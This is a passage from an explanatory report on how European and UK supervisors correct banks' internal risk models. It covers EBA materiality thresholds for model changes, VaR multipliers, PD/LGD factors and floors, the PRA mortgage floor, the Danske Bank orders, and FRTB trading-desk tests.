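The ECB's floor applies to model changes that need its approval, and the EBA wants fewer changes to need approval. The EBA's *Final Report on Draft RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026) appeared on the same day as the ECB's announcement. Regulatory technical standards (RTS) are detailed rules that become law only after the European Commission endorses them, and KPMG noted that these standards were still awaiting endorsement.

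EU law sorts model changes into three groups. Material changes need approval. For some others, the bank must notify the supervisor at least two months in advance, giving the supervisor time to object or reclassify the change as material. For the rest, the bank need only notify the supervisor afterwards.

A change is material if it reduces RWA by enough. The two thresholds are 1.5% of the bank's total RWA for credit risk and 15% of the RWA covered by the rating system that the bank is changing. Many changes have also counted as material because of their type, whatever their effect on capital. The EBA wants to shorten that list to three kinds of fundamental change:

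- **The definition of default.** One example is a switch between judging default for each retail borrower and judging it for each loan.
- **The design of the model.** This includes replacing a simple regression with a neural network, or the bank's own default records with external ratings.
- **The method of turning ratings into estimates of risk.** This includes a new way of allowing for the higher losses in a downturn.

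Other changes would need approval only if they crossed a numerical threshold. Below it, the bank would only have to notify the supervisor before dropping years of data, adding or removing a factor that predicts default, or altering the rules for overriding a rating. Some of these changes can lower a bank's estimates without anyone cheating. The bank would set the threshold itself for several of the tests of what is "fundamental".

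The EBA argues that the large number of applications has strained supervisors, delayed model improvements and left too little time to investigate emerging risks. It adds that the new Basel floors limit how much a bank can gain from a flawed model. These are fair points, but the thresholds combine oddly with the ECB's floor.

If the bank with the EUR 50 billion portfolio has total RWA for credit risk of EUR 500 billion, a change that cuts RWA by EUR 8 billion exceeds both thresholds, since it removes 16% of the portfolio's RWA and 1.6% of the total. The bank needs approval, and until the investigation it can count a reduction of only EUR 1 billion. A change that cuts RWA by EUR 7 billion removes 14% and 1.4%, so it falls below both thresholds. If that change isn't fundamental and the supervisor doesn't object within two months, the bank can count the whole EUR 7 billion.

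The smaller change would release EUR 560 million of capital straight away, and the larger one only EUR 80 million. Because of this, some banks will presumably design changes that stay just below the thresholds.

The EBA has anticipated that a bank might disguise a large change as several small ones. A bank must group modifications to the same rating system and measure their combined effect. But it may split a change that takes more than a year to introduce, if it notifies the supervisor of its plan. The bank's validation unit must also check how the bank has classified each change. These safeguards should work if supervisors read the notifications carefully, but supervisors are short of time, which is partly why the EBA is proposing the reform.

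### What the bank certifies and what the floor misses

Both reforms place more weight on the bank's own control staff. The ECB justifies this by saying that its review of models and the EBA's programme of repairs substantially improved both the models and the functions that check them. The evidence is mixed, however. In the ECB's 2021 report on that review, the organisation and work of internal validation were among the most common subjects of findings about banks' general practices. Banks have had five years to improve since then. Validators also have an advantage over visiting inspectors because they can read every file and question the people who built the model, but their employer saves money if they approve it.

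The EBA would meanwhile relax the rules on changes to validation. A bank that removed a validation test without replacing it, or lowered the pass mark, would have to notify the supervisor in advance but would no longer need approval for that reason alone. The EBA says supervisors already examine validation in their annual reviews. That might be enough in ordinary times, but this seems an odd time to loosen the rules, because the ECB is starting to rely on banks' validation when it approves models.

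If the certification is wrong, the floor limits how far the figure can fall below the old model's, but the old model's figure may itself be too low. Suppose the adequate figure for the portfolio is EUR 60 billion, the old model produces EUR 50 billion and the new one EUR 42 billion. The floor keeps the figure at EUR 49 billion, which prevents most of the further decline. This is still EUR 11 billion below the adequate figure, which makes the capital requirement EUR 880 million too low.

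The floor would not stop a bank from using an inadequate correction. If the bank responded to a finding by raising the figure for the same portfolio from EUR 50 billion to EUR 53 billion, the new figure would be above the floor and the bank could start using it quickly, even though it was still EUR 7 billion too low. A limitation from an earlier decision would help, because it stays in force until the ECB confirms that the bank has met the linked obligations. Without a limitation, the fast procedure would not reveal the remaining gap.

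The comparison with "current" risk weights may also become less useful over time. The ECB says banks no longer have to maintain both models, so the floor is probably based on the old model's results at the time of the switch. If a recession then weakened the borrowers, the old model might have produced EUR 58 billion by the following year, while the floor stayed at the level set before the recession. The ECB has not said in its announcement whether a second change before the investigation would start from the original risk weights or the reduced ones. If it started from the reduced ones, five successive changes could lower the floor from EUR 50 billion to about EUR 45 billion.

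Despite these gaps, the reform looks like an improvement on a system in which banks waited a year or more to replace models that everyone agreed were worse. The floor also gives honest banks the right incentive, since a bank that expects to save another EUR 560 million will want an inspection. A bank whose old model already set its capital requirement too low lacks this incentive and may never apply for a change. The ECB will have to find those banks itself, using the inspectors freed by the reform.

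## How are multipliers and capital add-ons calculated?

A supervisor corrects a trading model by raising a multiplier that starts at 3, and the increase depends on the number and severity of the faults its inspectors found. It corrects a credit risk model mainly by raising the bank's PD or LGD estimates, in the euro area usually by 5% to 20%. If the error isn't in a single estimate, the supervisor can instead add an amount for the portfolio or the whole bank. Each method requires a rough estimate of the error's size, which is hard to get from a model the supervisor doesn't trust.

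### The multiplier for trading models

A VaR-based requirement combines two estimates of the loss over ten trading days that a bank's current trading positions should exceed only 1% of the time. The bank calculates ordinary VaR daily from recent market data, normally covering at least a year, as *Article 365 VaR and stressed VaR Calculation* (2022) requires in the UK's copy of the EU rules. It calculates stressed VaR at least weekly, using data from a continuous twelve-month period of severe market stress, which keeps the requirement from falling sharply after a few calm years.

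capital = max(VaR, m_c × average VaR) + max(sVaR, m_s × average sVaR)

VaR and sVaR are the latest figures, the averages cover the previous 60 business days, and m_c and m_s are the multipliers. The latest figure sets the requirement only if it exceeds the average times its multiplier, so in practice the requirement is nearly always the multiplied average.

Under *Article 366 Regulatory back testing and multiplication factors*, each multiplier is a base of at least 3 plus an addition between 0 and 1. The addition is automatic and depends on the number of overshootings in the last 250 business days. It is 0 for fewer than five, 0.4 for five and 0.5 for six, and rises to 1 for ten or more. An accurate model should have two or three overshootings in that period, but a market shock can cause many at once, so regulators relaxed the multipliers in 2020.

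The words "at least" let the supervisor set a qualitative increase for a poorly built model, regardless of its record of overshootings. The supervisor needs this power because 250 days is a short test, and a bank that misprices some of its options may get through a calm year without an overshooting.

In its review of internal models, the ECB used a single method to set the qualitative increase for 30 banks. It converted the number and severity of the findings each bank had not yet remedied into an increase in each multiplier. The average increase was 0.63 for VaR and 0.65 for stressed VaR, on top of the base of 3. Compared with their previous levels, multipliers rose at half the banks, by about 0.5 on average. Eight banks got a lower VaR multiplier, and the rest saw no change.

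Since only open findings count, a bank that repairs its model has a clear case for a lower multiplier. But in its description of the method, the ECB lists the inputs but not their weights, so an outsider can't work out how much a single F4 finding raises the multiplier.

Suppose a bank has an average VaR of EUR 20 million and an average stressed VaR of EUR 45 million. With both multipliers at 3, its capital requirement is 3 × 20 + 3 × 45 = EUR 195 million. If the supervisor raises both to 3.5 because of poor model quality, the requirement becomes 70 + 157.5 = EUR 227.5 million, an increase of a sixth. Six overshootings would add another 0.5 to each multiplier and bring the requirement to EUR 260 million. With the average increases from the ECB's review and no overshootings, the requirement would be about EUR 237 million.

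A multiplier works well if the model understates every loss by roughly the same proportion. If the model leaves a risk out, a fixed add-on works better, because multiplying VaR adds little capital for a portfolio in which the missing risk is large and VaR is small.

The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) did this with UBS. According to *Finma hits UBS with $7bn add-ons*, a Risk.net report, FINMA added USD 5.5 billion to the bank's market RWA to account for time decay. An option loses value as its expiry approaches even if prices don't move, so a model that leaves out the passing of ten days can miss part of the loss. At 8% of RWA, the add-on required UBS to hold another USD 440 million of capital.

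FINMA made a similar correction to UBS's model of losses from defaults and downgrades, adding USD 1.4 billion of RWA for hedges that might expire before the positions they protect (*Finma add-on drives UBS's market RWAs to eight-year high*). UBS also cut its RWA by USD 1.3 billion when it updated its VaR model in late 2022, but FINMA offset nearly all of that reduction with a temporary add-on of USD 1.2 billion (*Finma cools off UBS's VAR model overhaul*). This add-on resembles the floor that the ECB now applies to revised credit risk models, except that FINMA chose the amount for one bank.

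Omissions of this kind are common enough that the ECB's guide has a chapter on "risks not in the model engines" under both the old and the new market risk rules.

The new rules replace VaR and stressed VaR with expected shortfall, which the bank calibrates to a period of stress. The Basel Framework therefore lowers the minimum multiplier from 3 to 1.5 and the largest automatic addition from 1 to 0.5. Supervisors can still add a qualitative increase, but an increase of 0.5 raises the result by a third on a base of 1.5, compared with a sixth on a base of 3. They will have to recalibrate their existing increases, or the same faults will lead to twice the percentage increase. The new multiplier applies only to the expected-shortfall part of the requirement, not to the separate charges for defaults and for risks with too little price data, or to the surcharge for trading desks with weak test results.

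### Three places to correct a credit risk model

Credit risk models have no standard multiplier, so the supervisor also has to decide whether to apply the correction under Basel's Pillar 1 or Pillar 2. Pillar 1 is the capital calculation under common rules, which includes internal models. Pillar 2 is the supervisor's own review of each bank, usually annual, after which the supervisor can require more capital.

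| Where | What the supervisor changes | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | The PD or LGD of every loan that the model covers, by a factor, a margin or a floor | The flaw lies in one estimate |
| Portfolio | The portfolio's total RWA, by an add-on, a factor or a floor | Several estimates are wrong at once |
| Whole bank | The capital requirement under Pillar 2 | The risk lies outside the models or belongs to no single portfolio |

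The ECB corrects the parameter by default. In its review, almost 65% of the factors on PD were between 1.1 and 1.2, and more than 60% of those on LGD were between 1.05 and 1.1. About a tenth of the PD factors for loans to households and small firms were above 1.5.

The effect of a multiplier on capital depends on which parameter it is applied to. In the IRB formula, capital is proportional to LGD, so a factor of 1.1 on the LGD of the EUR 10 billion mortgage book raises the requirement by 10%, from EUR 120 million to EUR 132 million. A factor of 1.2 on the PD raises the requirement by only 13%, to EUR 136 million, because the share of borrowers who default in a very bad year grows more slowly than the PD. If the supervisor wanted 20% more capital, it would need a PD factor of about 1.32.

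The main advantage of correcting a parameter is that the correction scales with the loan book. The LGD factor of 1.1 adds EUR 12 million to the bank's capital requirement. This would fall to EUR 6 million if the bank sold half the mortgages and rise to EUR 24 million if it doubled the book. A fixed add-on of EUR 150 million of RWA also adds EUR 12 million today, but that amount would not change in either case. Scaling is useful because the ECB estimates the effect of its corrections from data that usually date from the start of the inspection.

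A parameter correction raises the capital requirement for the loans that the model misjudges, especially those with the highest risk weights. A bank that uses the corrected estimates to set its interest rates will charge more for those loans. An add-on to the portfolio total doesn't show loan officers which loans should carry a higher rate.

The supervisor can phase in the correction. *Finma multipliers swell Swiss banks’ credit RWAs* describes how FINMA phased in a multiplier, quarter by quarter, on the corporate exposures of the investment banks at UBS and Credit Suisse. This gives the bank time to build up capital, but until the phase-in ends, the requirement is lower than the supervisor thinks it should be.

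When a bank discovers the fault itself, the January 2022 version of the UK PRA's *Notification and approval of changes to approved models* tells it to leave the PD and LGD models unchanged and add an amount to the portfolio's RWA. Otherwise a bank could rewrite an approved model and call the change a correction. The bank must report each adjustment to senior management, with the date it discovered the fault and a timetable for the repair. The PRA expects the adjustment to last no more than six months.

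The PRA accepts only adjustments that increase RWA, and a bank may not offset one portfolio against another. If one data error understates RWA by GBP 200 million and another overstates it by GBP 100 million in a different portfolio, the bank must add the full GBP 200 million. This is harsh on a bank that has found two honest mistakes, but allowing offsets would give banks a reason to look hardest for errors that overstate RWA.

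### A minimum for British mortgages

The PRA has also used a permanent correction. *Internal Ratings Based UK mortgage risk weights* (2021) requires a bank's IRB risk weights for UK home loans to average at least 10%, excluding loans already in default. The rule took effect on 1 January 2022. A bank with GBP 50 billion of such mortgages at an average weight of 8% would have to raise its RWA from GBP 4 billion to GBP 5 billion and hold another GBP 80 million of capital.

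The PRA argued that banks had few records of extreme falls in house prices, that different banks gave very different weights to similar loans, and that the weights had been falling for years. British weights were also low by international standards and far below those of the standardised approach. These are good reasons to suspect that some weights were too low, though the PRA didn't claim to have found a particular mistake. None of these reasons shows that the right minimum is 10% rather than 9% or 12%.

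The PRA had also proposed a minimum of 7% for each loan, but dropped it after ten responses to its consultation. It accepted that 7% implied a higher PD than the historical data showed, and that the models would no longer have distinguished between the many loans at the minimum. Data from the banks also showed that the proposal would cost more, and affect more banks, than the PRA had expected.

The advantage of a minimum average over a minimum for each loan is that banks can still give very safe loans a low risk weight. But a bank with an average of 8% can also replace some safe mortgages with riskier ones without needing more capital until its average reaches 10%. Two respondents warned that large banks might move into riskier lending, but the PRA thought this unlikely to happen to any significant degree.

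Several banks asked the PRA to use a Pillar 2 buffer instead. The PRA refused because it was concerned about the risk weights themselves. Supervisors expect a bank to be able to run down a buffer in bad times, so a buffer is a poor substitute for capital the bank should already have been holding.

### Denmark's order to Danske Bank

In June 2013 the Danish Financial Supervisory Authority ordered Danske Bank, the country's largest, to change parts of its IRB model and raise the risk weights of its corporate loans by the end of the year. Danske Bank (2013) estimated that the orders would eventually add about DKK 100 billion to RWA of DKK 797 billion. Its total capital ratio would have fallen from 21.6% to about 19.1% with no change in its capital or its borrowers.

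The bank objected publicly, which *Danske Bank RWA spat worries modelling experts* (Newton) describes as unusual. Danske said the FSA had approved the model and all material changes to it, but was now relying on "high-level comparisons" with other banks' risk weights. Those banks had different borrowers and methods, so Danske thought the comparisons couldn't show that its model was wrong. It proposed that an independent third party validate the model.

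Danske's argument had some merit, because a simple comparison of average risk weights would mix the effect of a bank's loans with the effect of its model. Its loans in Ireland, which had just been through a property crash, accounted for 4 percentage points of the group's 36% average risk weight, according to The Irish Times' *Danske Bank told Irish arm adds to risk*. EU lawmakers later wrote, in benchmarking rules published on EUR-Lex, that supervisors should examine what drives the differences between banks' results as well as the results themselves, and that standardised results should serve as benchmarks in this assessment, not as floors.

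But if the bank's argument went much further, it would leave supervisors nearly powerless, because they often can't prove an error from a bank's own data. A bank whose risk weights are low for no apparent reason should have to explain them.

Danske Bank (2013) appealed against three of the four orders in July while it carried them out. It dropped the appeal in 2014, so the appeal board never ruled on whether a regulator may set the size of a correction by comparing banks. The FSA then ordered a separate DKK 2.7 billion increase in the bank's retail RWA, according to The Irish Times' *Danish regulator reprimands Danske Bank*. The 2013 order on corporate loans had no expiry date because it changed the model itself.

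### Add-ons for the whole bank

The Danish case also shows how a supervisor can avoid requiring capital twice for the same flaw. The additional RWA raised Danske's Pillar 1 requirement by DKK 8 billion, from DKK 64 billion to DKK 72 billion. The bank already held extra capital under Pillar 2 for some of the same risk, so the FSA let it reduce those add-ons by a net DKK 2 billion or so across the four orders. Its overall requirement therefore rose by about DKK 6 billion.

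An RWA add-on can also automatically increase a Pillar 2 requirement, as the output floor can. If that requirement is 2% of RWA, an add-on of EUR 750 million for the mortgage model raises the bank's capital requirement by EUR 60 million under Pillar 1 and another EUR 15 million under Pillar 2. The supervisor can remove the overlap only if it recorded what the 2% was meant to cover.

A Pillar 2 add-on is useful when a supervisor suspects that a bank has too little capital but can't assign the shortfall to a model, or when it needs to act before its model specialists have finished. New Zealand's central bank did something similar when it raised Westpac New Zealand's minimum ratios after Westpac broke the rules on internal models. The drawback is that the published CET1 ratio stays the same, so investors who compare it with another bank's would not see that the supervisor considers the RWA too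 low.

Some Pillar 2 add-ons address compliance or governance problems rather than models. In May 2018, after suspected money laundering at Danske's Estonian branch, the Danish FSA called for DKK 5 billion of extra capital for compliance and reputational risk (*Decision concerning Danske Bank's management and control*). It later raised this to at least DKK 10 billion (*Danske Bank's follow-up to the Estonia case*). The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) has also imposed capital add-ons for poor governance.

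The DKK 10 billion add-on was larger than the increase from the 2013 model orders, but it did not correct any PD or LGD, and fixing a model would not have removed it. A supervisor should separate add-ons for model errors from add-ons for other problems so that the bank knows what it has to fix. The qualitative increase in the VaR multiplier does not fit neatly into either group, because open findings can concern poor documentation or weak validation as well as wrong numbers.

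### How large is the error?

A supervisor can easily set an add-on if it knows what the model should have produced. Otherwise the add-on is partly guesswork, and how much depends on what is wrong with the model.

Some faults are arithmetic errors. In a hypothetical ECB example, a bank's borrowers increase from 500 to 2,400 over seven years while its yearly default rate falls from 5% to 2.3%. The rules require the average of the seven yearly rates, which is 3.1%. Several banks in the review had instead divided all defaults by all borrowers. In the example, this produces 2.7%, because it gives more weight to the later years, when the bank had more borrowers and lower default rates. The inspector can recalculate the figure from the bank's records, and multiplying the PD by 1.13 corrects it.

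Correcting other faults requires a judgement about the future. In another of the ECB's examples, the average default rate is 1.6% over 2005–2017 but 0.8% over 2013–2017. A bank that used only the later years left out the financial crisis, and EU guidelines require the average to reflect bad years appropriately. If the full period is the right basis for the average, the factor should be 2. It should be lower if crises happen less than once every thirteen years, but the bank can't tell from its records how much lower.

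For loans that rarely default, even the full record provides little information about the true PD. One default in ten years among 200 large companies suggests a PD of 0.05%, but if the companies default independently, a true PD of 0.13% would still produce at most one default about a quarter of the time, and a true PD of 0.19% about a tenth of the time. A supervisor could therefore justify multiplying the estimate by 2.6 or 3.8, depending on how cautious it wants to be. In practice, supervisors rarely set factors that high. In the ECB's review, almost 10% of the PD factors for such portfolios were above 1.5. Banks supplement their records with outside data and add safety margins, so the remaining error may be smaller than this calculation suggests.

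When the ECB had no reliable estimate of the error, it often used a floor from the simpler rules instead. If it doubted a bank's LGD estimates in general, it required the bank to use at least the LGD that the regulator sets under the foundation approach, which was 45% for unsecured loans. If a bank's model had estimated 30%, its requirement for those loans would have risen by half. If the ECB also doubted the estimates of how much borrowers would owe at default, it applied the floor to the portfolio's RWA instead. In a few cases it doubted the PD as well and set the floor at the result of the standardised approach. Floors at the foundation level appeared in 36% of its decisions on loans to large companies, banks and similar borrowers.

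This is probably the best answer to the problem, because the supervisor only has to believe that the standard figure is adequate, not know how wrong the model is. That belief may be false for a particular bank, since a floor of 45% is too low if the bank would really lose 60%. The ECB regards such a floor as milder than revocation, because the bank can choose whether to repair the model or give it up. The bank has a good reason to do one or the other, as it is paying to maintain a model that saves it little or no capital.

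UK regulators are considering a more permanent version for mortgages. The Bank of England, which includes the PRA, has published a discussion paper on letting banks model the PD while the regulator fixes the LGD. This would suit banks that lack the data for a full LGD model, and the PRA would have one fewer estimate to correct.

The VaR multiplier is based on a score for the inspectors' findings, which also avoids measurement. Scoring is consistent between banks and rewards them for fixing problems, but it doesn't estimate the missing capital. One wrong assumption about how prices move together could ruin a bank in a crisis, while ten gaps in the documentation might cost it nothing. Grading the findings by severity helps, though the grades also reflect the inspectors' judgement.

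Even a correct factor can become wrong later if the model ranks borrowers badly. Suppose half of a bank's customers have a true PD of 2% and half have 0.5%, but the model gives everyone 1%. A factor of 1.25 raises the average to the correct 1.25%. The bank still offers both groups the same interest rate, which is too low for the risky customers and too high for the safe ones. If the risky group therefore grows to 80% of the book, the true average rises to 1.7%, but the corrected model still reports 1.25%. The supervisor could keep raising the factor, but it would do better to make the bank rebuild the model or move those loans to the standardised approach.

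## When must a bank use the standardised approach for part of its business?

A bank must use the standardised approach for every portfolio or trading desk that its permission doesn't cover. A supervisor can narrow the permission to the parts of the business that comply, and a bank can ask to give up a model it no longer wants. Under the new Basel rules for trading books, a desk also loses its model automatically if it fails a statistical test. At the end of 2026 this test had not yet taken effect in the EU, the UK or the US, and many banks had already decided not to model their trading books at all.

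### Why the ECB often sets a floor instead

A bank may have to use the standardised approach for a whole type of risk as well as for particular portfolios. ANZ New Zealand lost permission to model operational risk but kept its credit risk models. In its review of internal models, however, the ECB often preferred to let banks keep a doubtful model, with a floor taken from a simpler approach. It did this mostly for loans that rarely default, because some banks had no representative data for estimating losses on them.

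Such a floor can leave a bank needing more capital than if it gave up the model, although the ECB regards the floor as milder than revocation. Suppose a bank estimates an LGD of 30% on half of its unsecured corporate loans and 50% on the other half, and the borrowers are otherwise alike. If each loan is floored at the foundation LGD, which was then 45%, the 30% loans rise to 45% and the others stay at 50%, so the average is 47.5%. The bank therefore needs almost 6% more capital than if it stopped modelling LGD and used 45% for every loan.

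If the floor applies to the portfolio's total instead, the bank counts the higher of the modelled total and the standard total.

The floor is milder than withdrawal because the bank keeps its permission. Once it has repaired the model, it needs the ECB to confirm the repair, whereas a bank that has lost permission must apply again. A bank subject to the floor also keeps using the parts of the model that work. If only the LGD is in doubt, the capital requirement still depends on the bank's own PD for each borrower, so a loan to a weak company requires more capital than a loan to a strong one. The standardised approach gives many companies without an external rating the same risk weight.

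For the ECB, the floor provides at least as much capital as partial use would, and the bank has less reason to complain that it is disproportionate. The ECB also pointed out that its floors were in line with the final Basel standards, which were going to eliminate many of those LGD models anyway.

A floor makes less sense when the supervisor distrusts the whole model. If the ECB sets the floor at the standardised result and the model always produces less, the model no longer affects the requirement, but investors may still mistake the portfolio's RWA for a modelled figure. Unless the bank has a credible plan to rebuild the model, the supervisor would do better to remove the portfolio from the permission.

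### The test for trading desks

Under the new trading-book rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), supervisors give permission to use the internal models approach (IMA) desk by desk. A desk is a group of traders with a common strategy, such as trading euro interest rate swaps. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets out two tests that each desk must pass every quarter to stay on the IMA.

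Back-testing counts the desk's overshootings over the past year (about 250 trading days). The desk must use the standardised approach if it has more than 12 overshootings at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. Both limits are nearly five times the number expected from an accurate model.

The profit and loss attribution test compares two calculations of the desk's result for the same day. The first is a "hypothetical" profit or loss. The bank revalues the positions the desk held at the previous day's close at today's prices, using the pricing systems behind its reported results. This figure leaves out trades made during the day, fees and commissions, so it differs from what the desk actually earned. The second is the gain or loss from the bank's risk model, which usually has simpler pricing and uses fewer market prices. If the two figures diverge, the model's simplifications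 have left out something that affects the desk's result.

The bank compares the last 250 pairs of results in two ways. It ranks the days from worst to best in each series and calculates the correlation between the ranks (the Spearman correlation). It also finds the largest gap between the two distributions (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic). The gap at any given amount is the difference between the two series in the share of the 250 days with a result at or below that amount.

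| Zone | Rank correlation | Largest gap | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80, and | below 0.09 | The desk keeps its model |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | The desk keeps its model, and the bank pays a surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70, or | above 0.12 | The desk must use the standardised approach |

The largest gap for a green desk can be at most 22 days, and a gap of more than 30 days puts a desk in the red zone.

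The two measures detect different faults. If a risk model halves every gain and loss, the correlation is still 1 because the ranks are identical. But the gap is about 0.16 for normally distributed results, which puts the desk in the red zone. If a model produces gains and losses of the right size on the wrong days, there is no gap, but the correlation is near zero.

Smaller errors can pass both tests. On the same assumption, a model that understates every gain and loss by a fifth has a gap of only about 0.05, well within the green zone. It would produce about eight overshootings a year at the 99% level, within the desk's limit of 12. The bank-wide back-test provides some protection. If every desk had this flaw, the bank would also have about eight overshootings, and its multiplier would rise by a quarter, from 1.5 to 1.88, which almost exactly offsets the understatement. If only one desk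 had the flaw, the multiplier might not change.

A desk can also fail the test because it is well hedged. Suppose the risk model's result differs from the pricing system's by a random error of about EUR 100,000 a day. If the desk's result typically moves by EUR 1 million a day, the correlation is above 0.99. If the desk hedges most of its risk and its result moves by only EUR 100,000, the same error reduces the correlation to about 0.69 and the desk falls into the red zone.

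A red desk can return to its model only when it reaches the green zone and has met the back-testing limits over the past 12 months. An improvement in its correlation from 0.65 to 0.75 isn't enough, although a desk that had fallen from green to 0.75 would keep its model. This stops desks near the boundary from switching back and forth every quarter.

Desks that pass must also account for at least 10% of the bank's total market risk requirement, or the bank may not use models for any of them. A bank that models only two small desks could therefore lose both models when one desk fails. Supervisors may let failing desks keep their models during extreme stress across markets, but the Committee reserves this for "very rare occasions".

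### What amber and red cost

The surcharge for amber desks is in a companion chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*:

surcharge = k × max(0, SA − IMA)

k = 0.5 × (SA of the amber desks / SA of the green and amber desks)

SA is the capital requirement under the standardised approach and IMA is the capital requirement under the model, both calculated for all green and amber desks together. If IMA is higher than SA, the surcharge is zero.

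Suppose SA is EUR 100 million, IMA is EUR 60 million and the amber desks account for 40% of the standardised requirement. Then k is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the surcharge is 0.2 × (100 − 60) = EUR 8 million. The bank's requirement for these desks is EUR 68 million.

The models save the bank EUR 40 million. If the saving is spread evenly, the amber desks contribute EUR 16 million of it, and the surcharge cancels half of that. If those desks went red, the bank would need EUR 40 million for them under the standardised approach and EUR 36 million for the rest under the model. Ignoring any hedging between the two groups, the total would be EUR 76 million, compared with EUR 68 million when the desks are amber and EUR 60 million when they are green.

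The formula works less well when the saving is uneven, because it depends on what all the models save, not on what the amber ones save:

| Saving on the amber desks | Saving on the green desks | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| EUR 2 million | EUR 38 million | EUR 8 million |
| EUR 16 million | EUR 24 million | EUR 8 million |
| EUR 36 million | EUR 4 million | EUR 8 million |

The amber models save a bank in the top row EUR 2 million but cost it EUR 8 million, so it would be better off without them. A bank in the bottom row keeps EUR 28 million of savings from models that have just failed to reach green. A supervisor worried about such a bank would have to add its own correction, such as a higher multiplier.

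The rules can also exclude a single risk from a model without moving the whole desk to the standardised approach. A bank may include a market price or rate in its expected-shortfall model only if there is enough evidence of real prices for it. In the UK version, the bank needs 24 verifiable prices over the past year, with at least four in every 90-day period, or 100 prices in total. If a corporate bond's credit spread, for example, doesn't meet this test, the bank has to calculate a separate loss for it in a stress scenario and add that to its capital requirement. If the bank can't produce a scenario that the supervisor accepts, it must use the largest possible loss.

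### Where the test stands at the end of 2026

EU banks haven't yet moved to the new rules, so no trading desk there has lost permission to use its model by failing the attribution test. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* calls the Commission's three-year relief a delay to the end of 2029. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* describes a multiplier that temporarily offsets the capital increase for banks that the new rules would otherwise hurt. For those banks, the delay and the multiplier have much the same effect.

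The Commission also planned to start work on permanent changes during 2026 (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). Their content was still unsettled in December, when *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that dealers wanted more recognition for diversification between asset classes. EU banks are therefore deciding whether to build models under rules that may change again before 2030.

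The UK has final rules, but they don't apply to models until 1 January 2028. A&O Shearman's *Draft Capital Requirements Regulation (Market Risk Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* (2026) describes draft legislation that would stop the new model requirements from applying during 2027. The rules already included a year in which a failed attribution test would not automatically remove a desk's model. The PRA's *CP9/26* (2026), a consultation paper published in June, proposes extending this to three years, so desks would not face automatic removal until 2031.

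The PRA wants the extra time because it isn't sure the thresholds are right. Banks have told it that the tests don't always distinguish good models from poor ones, and some have criticised the correlation test in particular. Banks would still report their results during the three years, and the PRA could act against a model it had concerns about.

This is a reasonable way to calibrate a test, but it gives up the main advantage of an automatic rule. A supervisor that has to decide whether to remove a model must argue with the bank, and may prefer to wait. Under an automatic rule, a failing desk moves to the standardised approach regardless. If the PRA sees many red desks in 2029 and acts on few of them, it will be hard to tell whether the test was wrong or the supervisor was lenient. The PRA could reduce this problem by recording why it did or did not act on each one.

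Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* explains that the US agencies' March 2026 proposal would make individual trading desks the basic unit for measuring market risk. The proposal's market risk rules would apply to the largest banks and to others whose trading assets and liabilities are at least USD 5 billion or at least 10% of their total assets. American banks won't face the desk test until a final rule takes effect.

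The proposal also favours the use of models more than the Basel standard does. The derivatives trade body ISDA estimated that US regulators had cut the capital impact of the new model rules by 59%, according to *US regulators cut FRTB’s IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds* (Bautzer, 2026). ISDA was lobbying for further cuts at the time, so it had no reason to exaggerate its members' existing gains. Market risk experts also say that several small differences from the UK rules add up to a stronger incentive to use models, according to *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves* (Wilkes, 2026).

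### Why many banks don't model their trading books

The PRA found that a "surprisingly small number" of the firms it supervises planned to use internal models, even though the standardised approach typically requires more capital, as the Bank of England acknowledges. PwC notes that no investment firm regulated by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority uses a market risk model or has applied to use one. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that Bank of Montreal and UBS chose the standardised approach in countries where the new rules already apply.

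This is partly because banks save less capital by using internal models under the new rules. The PRA says the charge for risks with too few prices makes up a material portion of modelled requirements, and that it covers significantly more risks than would be expected from the PRA's older framework. The output floor limits the saving further. A bank also has to pay for the data, the daily calculations and the staff, and it risks a desk falling into the red zone after a bad quarter.

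Modelling only a few desks can increase the requirement. Suppose a bank has two desks that partly hedge each other. The standardised requirement is EUR 70 million for both desks together or, calculated separately, EUR 50 million for desk A and EUR 45 million for desk B. The bank gets permission to model desk A, which lowers that desk's requirement to EUR 30 million. Under the current UK rules, the bank adds this to the EUR 45 million for desk B and needs EUR 75 million. The total rises by EUR 5 million because the bank loses EUR 25 million of recognised hedging, which exceeds the EUR 20 million reduction for desk A.

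This is a serious obstacle, because a bank will normally want to start with a few desks. The PRA proposes to set the requirement for desk B at the standardised requirement for both desks minus that for desk A, which is 70 − 50 = EUR 20 million. The total would then be EUR 50 million. The same change would also limit the increase in the bank's requirement when a desk fails its test and leaves the model, because the calculation would still recognise the hedge.

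The PRA would also make it easier to keep illiquid risks in the model. Risks with long liquidity horizons would need only 16 prices a year instead of 24. If a risk had too few prices but otherwise good data, the bank could model it and face a smaller additional charge. The PRA estimates that the whole package would benefit firms by between GBP 1.8 million and GBP 60 million a year, mostly through greater use of models and changes to this charge. The wide range suggests that the PRA doesn't know how many banks will respond.

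Risk managers expect the reforms to increase the use of internal models only modestly, with models on a limited number of desks (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). If they are right, the threat of moving a desk to the standardised approach will matter to few banks, because most desks will already be using it.

A standard formula can misjudge an unusual portfolio, even though it usually produces a higher capital requirement than an internal model. A bank without a regulatory model also has less reason to spend money on measuring its trading risk well. The PRA says it would expect "a reasonable number" of firms to use the more risk-sensitive approach.

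### Giving up a credit risk model

Banks are also reducing the number of credit risk models they use, with the ECB's encouragement. The number of rating systems at euro area banks fell by 18% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, according to the ECB's *Supervision of internal models evolves with regulatory developments* (2025). The number for smaller portfolios fell by about 30%. The share of exposures that banks model fell by only 3.3%, so they were mostly dropping models that covered a small share of their exposures.

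Under Article 149 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank needs its supervisor's permission before it can stop using a model. The bank must show that it isn't making the change to reduce its capital requirement, that the nature and complexity of its exposures make the change necessary, and that the change won't materially harm its solvency or its ability to manage risk. These conditions also apply to a move from the advanced to the foundation version of IRB.

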